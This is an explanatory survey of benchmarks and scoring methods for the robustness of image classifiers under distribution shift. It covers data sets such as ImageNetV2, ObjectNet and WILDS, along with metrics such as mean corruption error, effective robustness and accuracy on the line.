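| Human B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Human C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Human D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Human E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

People had the most trouble telling similar animals apart, especially the 118 dog breeds. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best human scored above 99% on both sets, while the best network scored 95% and 89%.

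The five people tested were the paper's own authors, not a random sample, and with 1,000 images per set each score is uncertain by a point or two. Three of them had also seen the images before, though not in the previous six months, and the two who had not did just as well. So the result is reasonably good evidence that nothing in the new images makes a drop of 5 points or more unavoidable. It also complicates the explanation that selection simply made the new images harder, because trained people should then have lost accuracy too. The findings could be reconciled if crowd workers scanning a grid of 48 pictures overlook images that a trained person would name correctly, and networks misclassify similar images.

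In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) attribute much more of the accuracy drop between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 to the labels. Across 315 models, accepting any valid label shrank the drop from 6–14 points to 0–11, and 78 models lost less than a point. A stricter score, based on whether a model ranks all the valid labels at the top, gave a gap of 0–6 points. They attribute these results to the larger share of images with several valid labels in ImageNetV2, 48% compared with 16% in the original ImageNet.

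That contrast is suspiciously large for two sets from the same website. The labels for the two sets came from separate annotation projects, and annotators who accept labels more generously will record more valid labels per image, so more predictions will count as correct. Anzaku and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Shankar's team of 34.4% and 30.0%, a far smaller difference. Since Shankar's team reviewed both sets under one procedure, their 5 to 8 points is the better estimate for the models of 2020. Some of that remaining gap may still come from how the images were selected, because multi-label scoring does not correct for selection.

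### Controlled photography: ObjectNet

ImageNetV2 shows that accuracy falls but not what changed in the pictures. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) decided in advance to vary the room, the viewpoint and the object's rotation. Photographs posted online tend to show a chair upright, from the front and in a living room, so a model can use the room as a clue to the object. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes and chose the room, viewpoint and rotation at random.

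Each worker received the name of an object but no example picture, because a picture might have influenced which chair or teapot they chose. An animated box on the phone's screen showed how to turn the object, and the worker lined the object up with the box in the camera view. The photographs covered four kinds of room, three viewpoints and 50 rotations. 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and the researchers kept 50,000. Nearly a quarter of the submissions were photographs of a screen, taken by workers who did not have the object. The researchers removed these partly because they were very easy for models to recognize. At about a minute and a half per picture and $10 an hour, wages came to roughly $24,000, which is low for a test set of this size.

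ObjectNet has 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. On those shared classes, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. The newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap stayed large. The builders released no training set and forbade researchers to tune any model on the images. They also added a one-pixel red border to each image so that anyone can check a training set for copies.

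The size of the drop is disputed. Ali Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset: Reanalysis and Correction*, objected that many pictures show several objects while the score accepts only one. He recovered 10 to 15 points of the loss by cropping each picture to the intended object. Most of the drop remained, so models naming other objects in the scene explained only part of it.

Other limits follow from the method. The objects had to be indoor items that workers could safely move, so there are no cars, animals or people. Workers matched the requested rotation only to within about 20 degrees, and some held the object, which gives models an extra clue. No one controlled the lighting.

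### The camera and the light: ImageNet-ES

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, which tests models under different lighting and camera settings. The researchers objected that benchmarks such as ImageNet-C degrade images after capture, while many real problems arise earlier, when light reaches the sensor, as may have happened in the Tesla crashes in glare.

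The researchers displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures, ten from each of 200 classes, on a large screen in a dark room. They photographed each picture with the ceiling lamps on and off, using many combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. ISO is the sensor's sensitivity, and raising it adds noise. Shutter speed sets how long light enters the camera, and aperture sets how wide the lens opens. They also took five shots of each picture on automatic exposure under each lighting condition. The resulting 202,000 photographs keep the labels and composition of the originals.

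Baek and colleagues reported that the right camera settings could raise the accuracy of a small network, EfficientNet, to about that of much larger ones. The settings that worked best for the network often differed from those that looked best to people, which automatic exposure aims for. A company with a fixed model and an adjustable camera could try changing the settings at little expense. Training on images taken with varied camera settings, in addition to the usual digital variations, also improved results on ImageNet-C.

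A screen emits its own light, though, so the lamps affect it differently from an ordinary object. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a second set, ImageNet-ES Diverse, because the first had only two lighting conditions. It has 192,000 photographs of printed versions of the same kind of picture, which do not emit light. Both sets consist of indoor photographs of flat images. They can be used to measure how bad exposure affects a classifier, but not the effects of rain on a lens or mist between the camera and a distant object.

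These sets include the original of every photograph, so they allow a direct check on synthetic tests. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied digital corruptions to the originals and ranked the images by how much probability a classifier still gave to the right label. Averaged over 44 classifiers, the riskiest fifth, where that probability was lowest, contained 67% of the failures in mildly difficult photographs of the screen and 45% of those in mildly difficult photographs of prints. Ranking by the model's confidence in the clean image found 58% and 36%, and a random fifth would contain about 20%. Digital corruptions therefore help to choose which images to test physically, but more than half of the failures on prints were outside the riskiest fifth.

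### Changed style: ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

ImageNet's labelling instructions told workers to avoid drawings and paintings. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced ImageNet-R to test models on these and other renditions. It contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons, graffiti, embroidery, origami, sculptures, tattoos and toys. Most of the images come from Flickr. Mechanical Turk workers and graduate students checked them. When it had to choose only among the 200 classes, ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs and 63.9% of the renditions.

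*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 black-and-white drawings for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The team searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name and removed irrelevant results by hand. When a class had too few images left, they added flipped and rotated copies. AlexNet recognised 12% of the sketches.

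Test sets of drawings and other artistic depictions are useful for exposing models that depend on texture and colour, because a drawing of a dog has the shape of a dog but no fur. They are less useful for predicting accidents. A warehouse robot rarely needs to recognise a drawing of a forklift, and a model that does very well on cartoons could still miss a real forklift in dust.

### Filtered for difficulty: ImageNet-A

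In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A from unmodified photographs that a classifier gets wrong. They downloaded images of 200 ImageNet classes from iNaturalist (a site for wildlife sightings), Flickr and a search engine. They discarded every image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, then selected 7,500 clear ones by hand from the rest. ResNet-50 fails on these images by construction, but other networks of the time did little better. DenseNet-121, which has a different architecture, classified only about 2% correctly.

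The filter exaggerates the failure that such a score suggests. Suppose ResNet-50 classifies 750 of 1,000 candidate photographs correctly. Only the other 250 enter the benchmark, so its score is zero. Suppose a better network classifies 850 of the 1,000 correctly, and 130 of its 150 errors are among those 250. It classifies the other 120 correctly and scores 48%. A gain of 10 percentage points on the full pool becomes a gain of 48 points on the benchmark, even though the second network isn't specially suited to hard images.

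Taori and colleagues observed this pattern in real models. Up to roughly the accuracy of ResNet-50, better performance on ImageNet brought almost no improvement on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each additional percentage point on ImageNet brought several on ImageNet-A. Rapid progress on the benchmark was thus partly a result of its design. The filter also penalises networks similar enough to ResNet-50 to share its mistakes, relative to equally accurate networks that make different ones.

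ImageNet-A remains a useful collection of odd failures, but a model's error rate on it does not estimate how often the model will fail in any real setting, because the builders first removed an unknown number of easier pictures. A company that built a fog test from the scenes its current system misses would have the same problem. Its next system would almost certainly score much better on that test, even if it had only replaced old mistakes with new ones.

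### More recent scores

The first results above are mostly from 2019 to 2021 and are now dated. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested a large network from Meta that had learned from about 1.7 billion unlabelled images, most of them originally from Instagram. They froze the network and trained only a simple classifier on top of it, using ImageNet.

| Test set | Early result | DINOv3 (2025) |
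|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 82.9% (PNASNet) | 88.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 72.2% (PNASNet) | 81.4% |
| ObjectNet | 40–45 points below ImageNet | 79.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.1% (ResNet-50) | 91.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 12% (AlexNet) | 71.3% |
| ImageNet-A | about 2% (DenseNet-121) | 86.9% |
| ImageNet-C (errors relative to AlexNet's 100, lower is better) | 76.7 (ResNet-50) | 19.6 |

Accuracy has improved most on the test sets that once looked hardest. This model still loses 7 points on ImageNetV2, the mildest of the sets. The table does not measure how well models handle unfamiliar images, because a training collection of Instagram pictures includes many tattoos, toys and badly lit kitchens.

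### Shifts from real uses: WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) assembles ten data sets from real applications, whereas none of the ImageNet variants corresponds to a task that someone needs done. It splits each data set so that the training and test data differ in a way they would in deployment. Three of the image data sets show how much the choice of split matters.

iWildCam consists of about 203,000 pictures from 323 automatic wildlife cameras, and the task is to name the animal, if there is one, out of 182 classes. A random split would put pictures from the same camera in both training and test sets, and the model could then benefit from having learned that camera's background. WILDS instead trains on 243 cameras and tests on 48 others. In the first results, accuracy was 75.7% at familiar cameras and 71.6% at new ones, which seems a minor loss. But a score that gives every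 species equal weight, the macro F1, fell from 47.0 to 31.0, because the model did much worse on rare animals. A conservation group looking for a rare cat would care far more about the second figure.

Camelyon17 contains about 450,000 patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the model has to decide whether each patch contains tumour tissue. The slides come from five Dutch hospitals, which differ in their patients, staining and scanners. Three hospitals supply the training data, researchers use a fourth to choose between models, and the fifth is the test. Accuracy fell from 93.2% on the training hospitals to 70.3% on the fifth. It also varied by several points between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, so a single run is poor evidence that a method works. The builders chose the fifth hospital because its slides looked most distinctive, so the test doesn't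 measure how a model would do at a typical hospital.

In FMoW, models classify the use of a building or piece of land in a satellite image into one of 62 categories. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards. Average accuracy fell from 59.7% to 53.0%, but it was only 32.3% in Africa, the worst region. All the regions appear in the training data, some far more often than others, so the benchmark tests performance on both later images and underrepresented regions. It does not test performance in regions missing from the training set.

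Larger models have improved these results without closing the gaps. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, adapted a model pretrained on web-scale data to iWildCam and reached a macro F1 of 46.0 at new cameras, nearly the original baseline's score at familiar ones. The new model scored 59.9 at familiar cameras, so its drop at new ones was still about 14 points, compared with 16 for the baseline in 2021.

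WILDS resembles deployment more closely than the other benchmarks do, but it lacks experimental control. A new wildlife camera differs from an old one in background, angle, lighting and the animals that pass by, and the score combines the effects of all these differences.

### Beyond naming the object

COCO is a standard data set for object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object and names it. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) built *COCO-O* to test detectors trained on COCO under distribution shift. It has 6,782 images in six groups: sketches, cartoons, paintings, tattoos, handmade objects and bad weather. Faster R-CNN, a widely used older detector, lost 55.7% of its usual score. Detectors built on large pretrained networks did much better. Only the bad-weather group resembles a hazard that a vehicle would meet, so the overall score mainly measures tolerance of artistic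 style.

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) contains 4,006 driving images collected in Switzerland, divided almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow. The task is segmentation, or assigning every pixel to a class such as road, person or car. Each image comes with a picture of roughly the same place in clear daylight, which annotators could use to work out what the fog or darkness was hiding. They marked the regions that remained ambiguous. This matters because in bad weather the label can be as uncertain as the prediction, and a benchmark without these marks will count some guesses as errors and others as successes.

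The usual score for segmentation is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class. An older network trained on clear-weather city streets scored 38% on ACDC. *MIC* (Hoyer, Dai and colleagues, 2023) reports 70.4% for a newer network that was also trained on unlabelled ACDC images. The two figures do not measure the same ability, because only the newer network was trained on images of bad weather. ACDC has no categories for dust, smoke or low sun, and its thousand images per condition will contain few rare events.

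When a robot makes an error, it also changes what the camera records next. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. It builds on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, on which good models succeed about 95% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* varies seven things, including the camera's position, the lighting, the background, sensor noise and the robot's starting posture. Modest changes to the camera position or starting posture could push success below 30%, while changes in lighting usually did less damage. The models also tended to ignore the instruction, which suggests that some had learned to repeat a movement that fitted a familiar scene.

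These kitchens and their lighting were simulated, and mistakes had no real consequences. But a real camera can slip a few centimetres on its mount without anyone noticing, and a test that changes only the camera position can show how much that affects performance.

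## How should robustness be scored?

Taori and colleagues compare two imaginary models. Model A classifies 80% of ordinary test images correctly and 75% of images under a distribution shift. Model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate under the shift, but it loses 14 points where A loses only 5. Which model is more robust depends on the score used, and every common score omits some relevant information.

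### Accuracy under shift and the drop in accuracy

The simplest score is accuracy under shift (acc₂), the share of shifted test images that a model classifies correctly. If a company is choosing between models A and B for a foggy port, and its test images resemble conditions there, it should choose B, which has the higher acc₂. The score is less useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method helps with fog in particular, because a method that improves accuracy on all images will also improve acc₂. Taori and colleagues found that such general improvements explained many published gains in robustness.

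The drop in accuracy, acc₁ − acc₂, measures how much worse a model does on shifted images than on ordinary ones, and it favours A. But it also favours weak models, since a model that guesses at random loses nothing under any shift. The same drop is also more serious when accuracy is high than when it is middling. A fall from 99% to 97% triples a model's errors, while a fall from 60% to 58% increases them by only 5%.

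### Mean corruption error

ImageNet-C yields 75 error rates for each model, which Hendrycks and Dietterich combine into one score. Let E(f, c, s) be the share of images that model f misclassifies under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error for c is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s),

where s runs from 1 to 5. The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of CE(f, c) over the 15 corruptions, usually multiplied by 100.

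Dividing by AlexNet's error rate keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it also makes some errors count more than others for no practical reason. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 60% of brightened images and 90% of noisy ones. Each additional percentage point of error then adds about 1.7 points to a model's corruption error for brightness but only 1.1 to its corruption error for noise, so a mistake on a brightened image counts one and a half times as much as a mistake on a noisy one.

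Adding up error rates across severities can also hide a sudden failure. A model with error rates of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% at the five severities gets the same score as one with 20, 20, 20, 40 and 100%. If the corruption is fog, an operator would want to know that the second model does at least as well as the first until the fog is densest, when it gets every image wrong.

Like acc₂, mCE improves when a model becomes more accurate overall. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative version, which subtracts each model's error on clean images from every term in the sums. It measures how much accuracy a model loses to corruption compared with how much AlexNet loses, and it favours weak models in the same way as the plain drop.

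### Worst-group accuracy

An average can rise while performance in one condition gets worse. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, where the groups might be regions, hospitals or kinds of weather. The satellite-image benchmark FMoW uses it, with regions of the world as the groups.

*Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) uses training data with 90% of images from a majority group and 10% from a minority group, and a shifted test set with equal numbers of both. This makes the effect of averaging easy to calculate. Suppose one model classifies 95% of majority images and 60% of minority images correctly, and a second classifies 97% and 50% correctly. The second model has higher accuracy on data with the training mix (92.3% against 91.5%) but lower accuracy on the balanced set (73.5% against 77.5%). Its worst-group accuracy is also 10 points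 lower.

The worst-group score depends on defining the right groups. If nobody recorded the weather, there is no fog group. Even with weather records, grouping by weather alone will miss a failure that occurs only in fog at night. When there are many small groups, the lowest score is also likely to be low partly by chance. And the worst group may be one that a particular operator never encounters.

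### Calibration

The scores so far count right and wrong answers and ignore how confident the model was. Confidence matters in any system that asks a person for help when it is unsure. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort n predictions into bins by confidence and compute

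ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, accₘ the share of them that are correct and confₘ their average confidence.

A network that is well calibrated on ordinary images can be poorly calibrated under shift. In *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024) trained networks on single objects cut out of driving footage, such as pedestrians, traffic signs and trucks. They tested the networks on footage from other recording set-ups, on real bad weather, and on simulated rain and fog. Both accuracy and the quality of the confidence estimates could fall sharply. They also report, from earlier work, that adjusting a network's confidence after training works well on familiar data but fails even under a mild shift. In one earlier benchmark, networks became more confident as the shift became more severe.

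Even a low calibration error on the shifted data can mislead, because opposite errors cancel within a bin. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence for every image in a set where a tenth of the images are foggy. If it is right on 84% of the clear images and 44% of the foggy ones, it is right on 80% overall and its calibration error is zero, but its confidence in fog is 36 points too high. Low calibration error also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If half of all images show a pedestrian, a model that always predicts one with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the images that show a pedestrian from those that don't.

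Diet and colleagues also measured how precisely the networks drew a box around each object. Heavy rain impaired naming objects more than locating them, while heavy fog did the reverse. A test that scored only the names would therefore underestimate how much fog impairs a car's ability to avoid an obstacle.

### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues wanted a score that separates robustness from general accuracy. They tested 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 conditions, producing about a billion predictions. The conditions included natural shifts, such as ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and neighbouring video frames, and many synthetic ones. Seventy-eight of the models were standard, meaning that their developers had trained them on the usual ImageNet images without specifically aiming for robustness. Most of the others used a robustness intervention or far more training data.

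For each shift, the researchers plotted every standard model as a point, with ordinary accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy under the shift on the vertical one. On most of the natural shifts the points lay close to a straight line. This line supplies a baseline β(x), the accuracy under shift that one would expect from a standard model with ordinary accuracy x. Effective robustness is what a model achieves beyond that:

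ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

A model on the line has ρ = 0, however accurate it is.

The line is straight only on suitable axes. In plain percentages, the step from 50% to 55% looks the same as the step from 94% to 99%, although the first removes a tenth of the errors and the second five-sixths. A straight line in percentages can also run past 100%. Taori and colleagues therefore rescale both accuracies with the logit,

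logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)),

which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. On this scale the step from 50% to 55% has length 0.2 and the step from 94% to 99% has length 1.8, and the scale has no end in either direction. The baseline then satisfies

logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b,

with slope w and intercept b fitted to the standard models.

For example, if w = 1 and b = −0.5, the line predicts that the shift will multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. Model A's odds on ordinary images are 4 to 1, so its predicted odds under the shift are 2.43 to 1, an accuracy of 70.8%. It scores 75%, so its effective robustness is about +4 points. Model B's odds on ordinary images are 9 to 1, so its predicted odds under the shift are 5.46 to 1, an accuracy of 84.5%. It scores 76%, so its effective robustness is −8.5 points.

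This illustrative line is close to a real one drawn through the ImageNet and ImageNetV2 scores of just two older networks, AlexNet and PNASNet, which has a slope of 0.91 and an intercept of −0.48. Meta's DINOv3 scored 88.4% on ImageNet in 2025, and the line predicts 79.7% on ImageNetV2 for a model with that score. DINOv3 scored 81.4%, so ρ would be 1.7 points. With a line through the same two networks in plain percentages, the prediction is 78.1% and ρ is 3.3 points. Two networks are too few for a serious baseline, but the example shows that the choice of axes can nearly double a model's apparent robustness.

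A high ρ does not make an intervention worthwhile, because the intervention could lower both accuracies and still leave the model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness,

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f),

where f′ is the model with the intervention and f the same model without it. They found a clear case in a test on video, which gives a model credit for a scene only if it is right on the worst frame in a neighbourhood of about 20. Networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations had an average ρ of +6.7 points on one such test. But among the ResNet-50 networks, the average τ was −8.5 points, so the training had made them less accurate on the very frames where they looked robust.

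Conversely, if an intervention turned model A into model B, τ would be +1 point even though effective robustness would fall from about +4 to −8.5. A company would still be slightly better off with B under this shift. Effective robustness helps researchers judge whether a method does more than raise accuracy in general, but it is the wrong score for choosing which model to put in a car.

Across the standard models, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy under shift very well. The line relating the two had an r² (the share of the variation between models that it accounts for) of 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet. Newer architectures raised accuracy under shift by about as much as their higher ordinary accuracy implied. Most interventions had no effective robustness on the natural shifts, including many that helped with altered images. Among the accurate models, the main exceptions were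 some trained on much more data, which were only 1 to 2 points above the line. Another network, trained on 300 million images, was 0.2 points below it.

### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) tested how far this regularity extends, using more than 3,000 trained models. Many of them classified images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. The paper rescaled accuracies with the probit, a function very similar to the logit.

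| Training data | Shifted test | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Repeated collection (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later satellite images, worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, after pretraining on ImageNet | New wildlife cameras | 0.881 |
| iWildCam only | New wildlife cameras | 0.536 |
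| Camelyon17 | New hospital | No precise line |

On shifts where the line holds, very different methods fall on it. On CIFAR-10.2, simple nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training image, lie on the same line as modern networks. Changing the length of training, or using between 1% and 80% of the training images, moves a model along the line but not off it. A developer facing such a shift can therefore reliably raise accuracy under it by raising ordinary accuracy, though there may be better ways.

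Older theory did not predict this. Its guarantees have the form

|acc_P(f) − acc_Q(f)| ≤ d(P, Q),

where d is a distance between the two distributions. If the distance is large, this allows almost any accuracy under shift.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which a line does appear. Each image is a list of d numbers, and the images in the two classes are scattered around the points μ and −μ, both with spread σ. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by weights θ, adds them up and uses the sign of the sum to choose a class. Its accuracy is Φ(m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖). Here m is the distance from the centre of a class to the decision boundary, in units of σ.

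Now let a shift multiply μ by a, multiply the spread by c, and push the centres some way in a random direction. If d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ that was chosen without knowledge of it, so the push hardly moves the centres towards the boundary. What remains is

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (a / c) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁).

Φ⁻¹ is the probit, so all such classifiers lie on one line with slope a/c, regardless of how their developers trained them.

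The derivation also suggests when the line should fail. A direction picked by an attacker who knows θ will not be perpendicular to θ. If a model has trained on other data that contain information about the direction, it may do better than the line predicts. If the noise varies in a different pattern from the images, models that are equally accurate on ordinary images can lose very different amounts of accuracy.

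Miller and colleagues tested the last prediction on CIFAR-10. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other, whereas ordinary Gaussian noise changes every pixel independently. When they used noise with the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good evidence that the explanation is right for noise, but weaker evidence that it is right for new cities or cameras, where nobody can describe the shift mathematically.

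Camelyon17, the tumour benchmark, is the most worrying exception because it comes from a real use. Models with about 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Strong data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images, reduced the spread considerably but did not eliminate it. Miller and colleagues suspect that many images from one slide or hospital are so alike that the test set contains fewer independent cases than images. Whatever the cause, a hospital could not use a model's published accuracy to predict the model's accuracy on the hospital's own slides.

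### Curves, reversals and hidden subsets

On Camelyon17 the points are scattered. Later studies found cases where the points follow a clear curve or a downward slope, so that models that are more accurate on the original data can be less accurate under shift. Teney, Lin and colleagues reported in 2023 that such inverse relationships occur on several real-world data sets, although earlier comparisons had almost never found them.

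Liang and colleagues trained 500 models on each of six data sets with a majority and a minority group. In one data set, most cats were indoors and most dogs were outdoors, so the surroundings were a spurious feature. The minority group was the outdoor cats and indoor dogs. When the models' accuracy on the minority was plotted against their accuracy on the majority, the points followed a curve, which bent more when the spurious feature was stronger. The curve appeared with different architectures and training lengths, and with or without pretraining.

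The lines that Miller and colleagues found are straight only after rescaling, so a curve in plain percentages does not by itself contradict them. But Liang and colleagues also found ranges in which higher accuracy on the majority went with lower accuracy on the minority. Rescaling cannot reverse that trend, so in those ranges an improvement on the ordinary test is a bad sign for the minority.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified one way to produce a reversal. It requires wrong labels in the training data and many nuisance features, which are image details irrelevant to the correct label. To fit a mislabelled image, a model has to memorise a link between the wrong label and some of these details. Such links do little harm on ordinary test images, but they lead to errors if the shift changes the details.

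They tested this by training more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a spurious feature for the label. With clean labels, accuracy under shift rose with ordinary accuracy, as usual. When the researchers corrupted each label with a probability of one half and trained the networks until the networks fitted every label, accuracy under shift fell as ordinary accuracy rose. When they stopped training earlier, the two still rose together, but the trend was weaker. In a simpler simulated setting, more training data increased ordinary accuracy and reduced accuracy under shift. Corrupting half of the labels is extreme, so the experiment shows that a reversal can happen, not that it is common. However, wrong labels are frequent in data gathered automatically from the web, and stopping training before a network has memorised them takes little effort.

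In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that models with higher ordinary accuracy can do better on a shifted test set overall but worse on a large subset of it. For each vision data set, they trained between 944 and 4,200 models and recorded which shifted images each one classified correctly. An algorithm then searched for a subset of a given size on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with ordinary accuracy. Such a search will always find a subset that fits the models it uses, so the researchers measured the correlation on other models. The table gives the largest subsets for which that correlation was −0.3 or lower.

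| Shifted test set | Images | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (everyday objects, another photo collection) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife, another camera) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
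| PACS (objects, tested on sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Across all the chest X-rays, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift was 0.86, but on the subset of 77% it was −0.60. Both figures can be correct because large gains on the remaining 23% can outweigh small losses on the subset. For example, suppose one model's accuracy under shift is 70% on the subset and 50% on the rest, while a model with higher ordinary accuracy scores 68% and 80%. The second model has the higher overall accuracy under shift, 71% compared with 65%, even though most patients would be better off with the first.

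The subsets are not simply the hardest images, because the correlation was near zero on the images that models most often misclassified. It stayed strongly positive on random subsets. The reversal on the X-rays also persisted when the researchers searched for subsets using one family of architectures and tested them on another, though its strength changed.

The makeup of the subsets is less clear. In the X-ray subset, 68% of patients had a certain kind of pleural finding, compared with 61% in the whole set, a difference too small for a doctor to identify which patients belong to the subset. Salaudeen and colleagues also count any correlation above 0.3 as accuracy on the line, a much looser standard than the near-perfect fits of Miller and colleagues. The X-ray correlation of 0.86 corresponds to an R² of about 0.74, so the X-rays never followed a tight line. In the preprint, Salaudeen and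 colleagues wrote that the upward trend "is often" an artefact of pooling, but in the conference abstract they wrote only that it "can be" one. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, since on PACS, for instance, the reversal affected just one image in sixteen.

Models that learn from images with captions and then classify without further training did not show the reversal. Their lowest correlation on the selected subsets was 0.62. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, since the ordinary and shifted images may have been equally new to these models, or equally familiar if the public data sets were in their training data.

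### Models with different training data

Calculating effective robustness requires an ordinary test set to measure acc₁ on. The ImageNet validation set is the obvious choice for models trained on ImageNet, but it is a mild distribution shift for a model trained on captioned web pictures.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of reference test set can reverse a comparison. They trained some models on ImageNet and others on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned pictures, and tested all of them on ImageNetV2. When ImageNet was the reference, the YFCC models seemed more robust, because most of them scored higher on ImageNetV2 than the baseline predicted from their reference accuracy. When the reference was held-out YFCC pictures, the ImageNet models seemed more robust. In both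 cases, the models that had not been trained on images like those in the reference set scored lower on it, so the baseline predicted a low accuracy under shift, which they exceeded.

The proposed remedy is to predict accuracy under shift from both reference sets at once:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b,

where x is accuracy on the first reference set and y accuracy on the second. The line becomes a plane, and effective robustness is a model's height above it.

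With ImageNet as the only reference, models trained on 15 million pictures from LAION, another web collection, had an average effective robustness of 6.0 points over four shifted test sets. With both references, the average was zero. For YFCC models, it fell from 2.6 to 0.8 points. The second reference improved the fit by far more than adding a variable would explain by itself. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons and other renditions, R² rose from 0.22 to 0.98. The plane fitted with both references also made better predictions for downloaded LAION models that weren't used to fit it. Their average effective robustness fell from 22.6 to 1.3 points, although on ImageNet-R they were still 7.5 points above the plane.

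The web pictures were useful, since the LAION models recognised renditions and sketches better than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy. A value of zero means that the LAION models' accuracy on pictures like their own training data explains this advantage, so there is no need to credit the training method with anything more.

The plane can also subtract too much. If a web collection contains many drawings, accuracy on its held-out pictures measures part of a model's ability to recognise drawings, and the plane removes that part from the score. Shi and colleagues assume that the two reference sets resemble each other much more than either resembles the shifted images, but they acknowledge that this becomes doubtful for very large collections. Their method also requires access to the training data, which many companies keep private.

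### Comparing the same image before and after

All the scores above compare totals for each test set. If the shifted set contains altered versions of the ordinary images, researchers can instead compare the results for each image before and after it was altered. In a September 2026 paper, Wei and colleagues sort these results into five states, a division they do not claim to have invented.

| State | Before the change | After the change |
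|---|---|---|
| Retained correctness (k) | Correct | Correct |
| Harmful flip (h) | Correct | Wrong |
| Correction (r) | Wrong | Correct |
| Persistent error (s) | Wrong | The same wrong answer |
| Changed error (w) | Wrong | A different wrong answer |

If h, k and r are shares of all images, accuracy is h + k before the change and r + k after it. The drop is therefore h − r, and very different values of h and r can produce the same drop.

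Two models can both fall from 80% to 75%, like model A, but differ in how many of their answers change. Suppose that in the first, 5% of the images flip from correct to wrong and none flip the other way, while in the second, 15% flip to wrong and 10% flip to correct. The two models have the same accuracy under shift, the same drop and the same effective robustness. But the second newly misclassifies three times as many images, and its answers change for at least a quarter of all images. An engineer who had checked the second model in clear weather would therefore know much less about what it does in fog than one who had checked the first.

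Even the five counts can leave out the most dangerous change. Suppose a system acts on an answer if its confidence is at least 0.8 and otherwise asks a person. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the model is right about two images before the change, with confidence 0.9 on the first and 0.6 on the second. Afterwards, it gives one correct answer with confidence 0.6 and one wrong answer with confidence 0.8. The counts are one retained correct answer and one harmful flip, regardless of which image the model now gets wrong.

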